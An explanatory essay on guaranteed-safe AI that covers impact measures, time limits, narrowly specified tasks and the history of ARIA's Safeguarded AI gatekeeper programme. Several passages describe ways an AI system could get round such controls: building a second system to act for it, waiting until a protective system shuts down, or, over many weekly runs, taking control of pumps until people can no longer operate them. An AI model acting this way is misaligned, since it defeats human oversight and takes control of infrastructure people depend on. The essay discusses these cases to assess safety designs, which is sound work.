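Researchers have developed other penalties for side effects, called **impact measures**. Two well-known ones measure what remains possible after an action instead of how much the action changed the world.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed **relative reachability** in 2018. For each state s, R∅(s) is how easily the system could reach s if it had done nothing, and R(s) is how easily it can do so after acting, both between 0 and 1. The penalty is

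the average over all s of max(0, R∅(s) − R(s)).

Suppose the waterworks has ten possible arrangements, and demolishing an old pumping station permanently rules out four of them. The penalty is 0.4. Repainting the station incurs almost no penalty, because someone can paint it again. The measure penalises only lost possibilities, so it gives the system much less reason to keep everything unchanged.

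Whether useful action remains possible depends on which states the model distinguishes. In a very detailed model, almost every action makes some states unreachable. Running a pump, for example, wears it in ways that are never exactly undone. Averaging over all those states could penalise useful work for trivial losses. But a model that tracks only water and chlorine would not register the demolition of a historic building. Engineers therefore have to decide which losses matter, and this brings back some of the value judgements that a coarse definition was supposed to avoid.

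Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli developed **attainable utility preservation**, which measures changes in the system's ability to achieve other goals. If Qᵢ(a) is how well the system could achieve goal i after action a, and ∅ means doing nothing, the penalty is

the average over all i of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)|.

If a waterworks controller gains access to the electricity grid, its ability to achieve some unrelated goal might rise from 0.2 to 0.9. The penalty for that goal would be 0.7, even though no harm has yet occurred. In experiments in small simulated worlds, penalties based on even randomly chosen goals could prevent many side effects.

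This measure is useful for preventing catastrophe because it targets the pursuit of power. But it tracks the system's own abilities, so people could lose theirs with little change in the measure. A system might also build a second system to act on its behalf while its own measured abilities stay the same.

The sceptic doubts that there is any simple quantity whose reduction always makes a system safer. Reducing one to an extreme degree might guarantee safety, but the sceptic would then expect the system to do nothing useful. This objection applies fairly well to impact measures. A strict limit on impact suits a controller with a bounded job, but ending a pandemic or preventing other people's AI systems from causing a catastrophe would have a large impact by almost any measure.

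### When the time runs out

Time limits are meant to make both power-seeking and lock-in less attractive. In the plan Kolly and Segerie describe, an agent's reward becomes negative after a set time unless the agent has shut down gracefully. They also suggest limiting each agent to one part of the environment and requiring several policies to agree before anything happens.

A time limit removes any guarantee about what happens afterwards, unless the specification covers later effects. For example, a system could finish building a new pipe within its permitted week and then shut down, and the pipe might start to poison people two years later.

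One answer is to let the system act for a week but check the consequences over 30 years. The guarantee then depends on the model staying accurate for 30 years. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong each hour, a guarantee of 99.98% for a week falls to about 77% for 30 years.

A hostile AI system outside the scheme could also wait to act until the protective system shuts down. Inside the scheme, a plan could extend over many runs if the same underlying model produces each week's policy. Suppose Q allows the share of pumps that only the AI system can operate to rise by one percentage point per run. Every weekly proof could be correct, yet after 100 weeks people would be unable to operate any of the pumps. Measuring the limit from a fixed starting date, rather than resetting it each week, would prevent this.

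### Solar panels and robot factories

Dalrymple thinks people could specify some valuable and ambitious tasks without causing paralysis. One example is a fleet of robots that install solar panels. They must not damage animals or irreversibly affect existing structures, and they may talk to people only by following a highly structured script. Another bounded task he gives is supplying clean water.

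Even the solar-panel specification needs tolerances. A robot that crosses a lawn will probably crush an insect, and one that fixes a panel to a roof has to drill holes. Taken literally, the conditions forbid the job, just as "nobody dies" does on the building site. But the robots do only a few kinds of thing, so someone could list the protected species and set a maximum hole size.

A critic of the plan found it implausible that anybody could make a robot-building factory provably safe, and considered such a factory about the minimum that people would need from AI for it to be useful. The critic also asked about household robots, software that people run on their own computers, and newly designed physical products.

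| Task | What the specification has to cover |
|---|---|
| Supplying clean water | Known contaminants, pressure and flow |
| Installing solar panels | Animals, buildings and a fixed script |
| Running a robot factory | The factory, and whatever its robots can do after they leave |
| Doing household chores | Every object, pet and person in each home |
| Talking freely with the public | Everything that words could lead people to do |

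Unlike an installed solar panel, a new robot keeps acting after the factory builds it. A proof about the factory could cover accidents on the production line without covering what its products do later. Engineers could restrict the factory to one verified robot design, but it would then be much less flexible than the one the critic had in mind.

The published reply to critics accepts much of this. It says that guaranteed safe AI suits areas where the science is well understood and chaotic behaviour does not dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It does not recommend the approach for chatbots, or for problems that depend on the choices of particular people. It argues that the approach could still be widely useful because people could apply it repeatedly, so that many narrow systems together cover a large part of the economy.

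The reply also argues that a simple model can be good enough for a difficult physical task. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that modeled the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot learned to beat beginners and some intermediate players. But nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's error. The example shows that a coarse model can support decent performance, which is easier than supporting a guarantee.

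Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, complained that advocates use well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but argue that it is important because we need guarantees about current and near-future AI in general. The complaint has force, because a safe grid controller does not make a general-purpose chatbot safe.

The reply's best answer is that narrow systems can reduce the damage other AI systems could do, for example by protecting water supplies from cyberattacks. This benefit is real, but it supports a weaker claim than the original. Dalrymple himself says the solar-panel robots would not end the period in which someone might deploy a catastrophic AI system. So tasks that are easy to specify can satisfy premise 3 without achieving the plan's purpose.

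### The test that ARIA planned

ARIA set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme, to test whether such systems could be useful as well as safe. The programme's original thesis appeared in February 2024. Dalrymple, its first director, had estimated in 2023 that his plan had about a 30% chance of working in time. Ammann now directs the programme.

The programme planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would allow another AI system to act only within agreed limits. It aimed to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow area, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials, and to improve on the performance and robustness of existing operations. Full use in that area was supposed to be worth billions of pounds.

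In the thesis, Dalrymple also hoped to persuade governments and companies that the approach could defend humanity against rogue AI within 15 years, while providing more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. He thought this might be enough for rivals to agree to use powerful AI only with such safeguards.

In November 2025, after general models had improved faster than expected, the programme dropped its plan to fund specialised ones. Dalrymple told ARIA that it would probably have found no suitable team anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to mathematical tools.

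The programme later cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity its main focus. According to the page for Ammann's programme, AI progress had also disproved the assumption that companies might keep high-risk AI from open release. In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann attributed the new direction to faster AI progress and the fading prospect of an international agreement. The programme now aims to make society more resilient and will end in late 2027.

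| Change | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| No funding for specialised models | Timing, with some support for premise 5 because general models can help with proofs |
| No reliance on an international agreement | Politics |
| Powerful AI in open use | Politics, because people can avoid the gatekeeper |
| No second round for physical applications | Timing, but it also leaves premise 3 with less evidence |
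| First demonstrations in cybersecurity | Timing, and a choice of problems that are easier to specify |

The stated reasons do not include a failed attempt to write a coarse definition of catastrophe, but the programme has not shown that such a definition works either. A successful grid controller would have been useful evidence that a specification about the physical world can be strict enough to matter while still permitting good performance. Verified software is a weaker test because engineers design the system they are modelling and can often state exactly what it should do.

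Some work on physical systems continues. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and is working with companies to test AI tools. Ammann still hopes to extend the programme to energy, transport and medical devices as its tools improve.

ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that, as of September 2026, the programme was still accepting proposals to build and verify security-critical components. Research on certificates and on formal certification of AI agents was active, while several other theory projects had closed. ARIA does not appear to have published a demonstration of an AI system running a grid, a supply chain or a clinical trial behind a gatekeeper.
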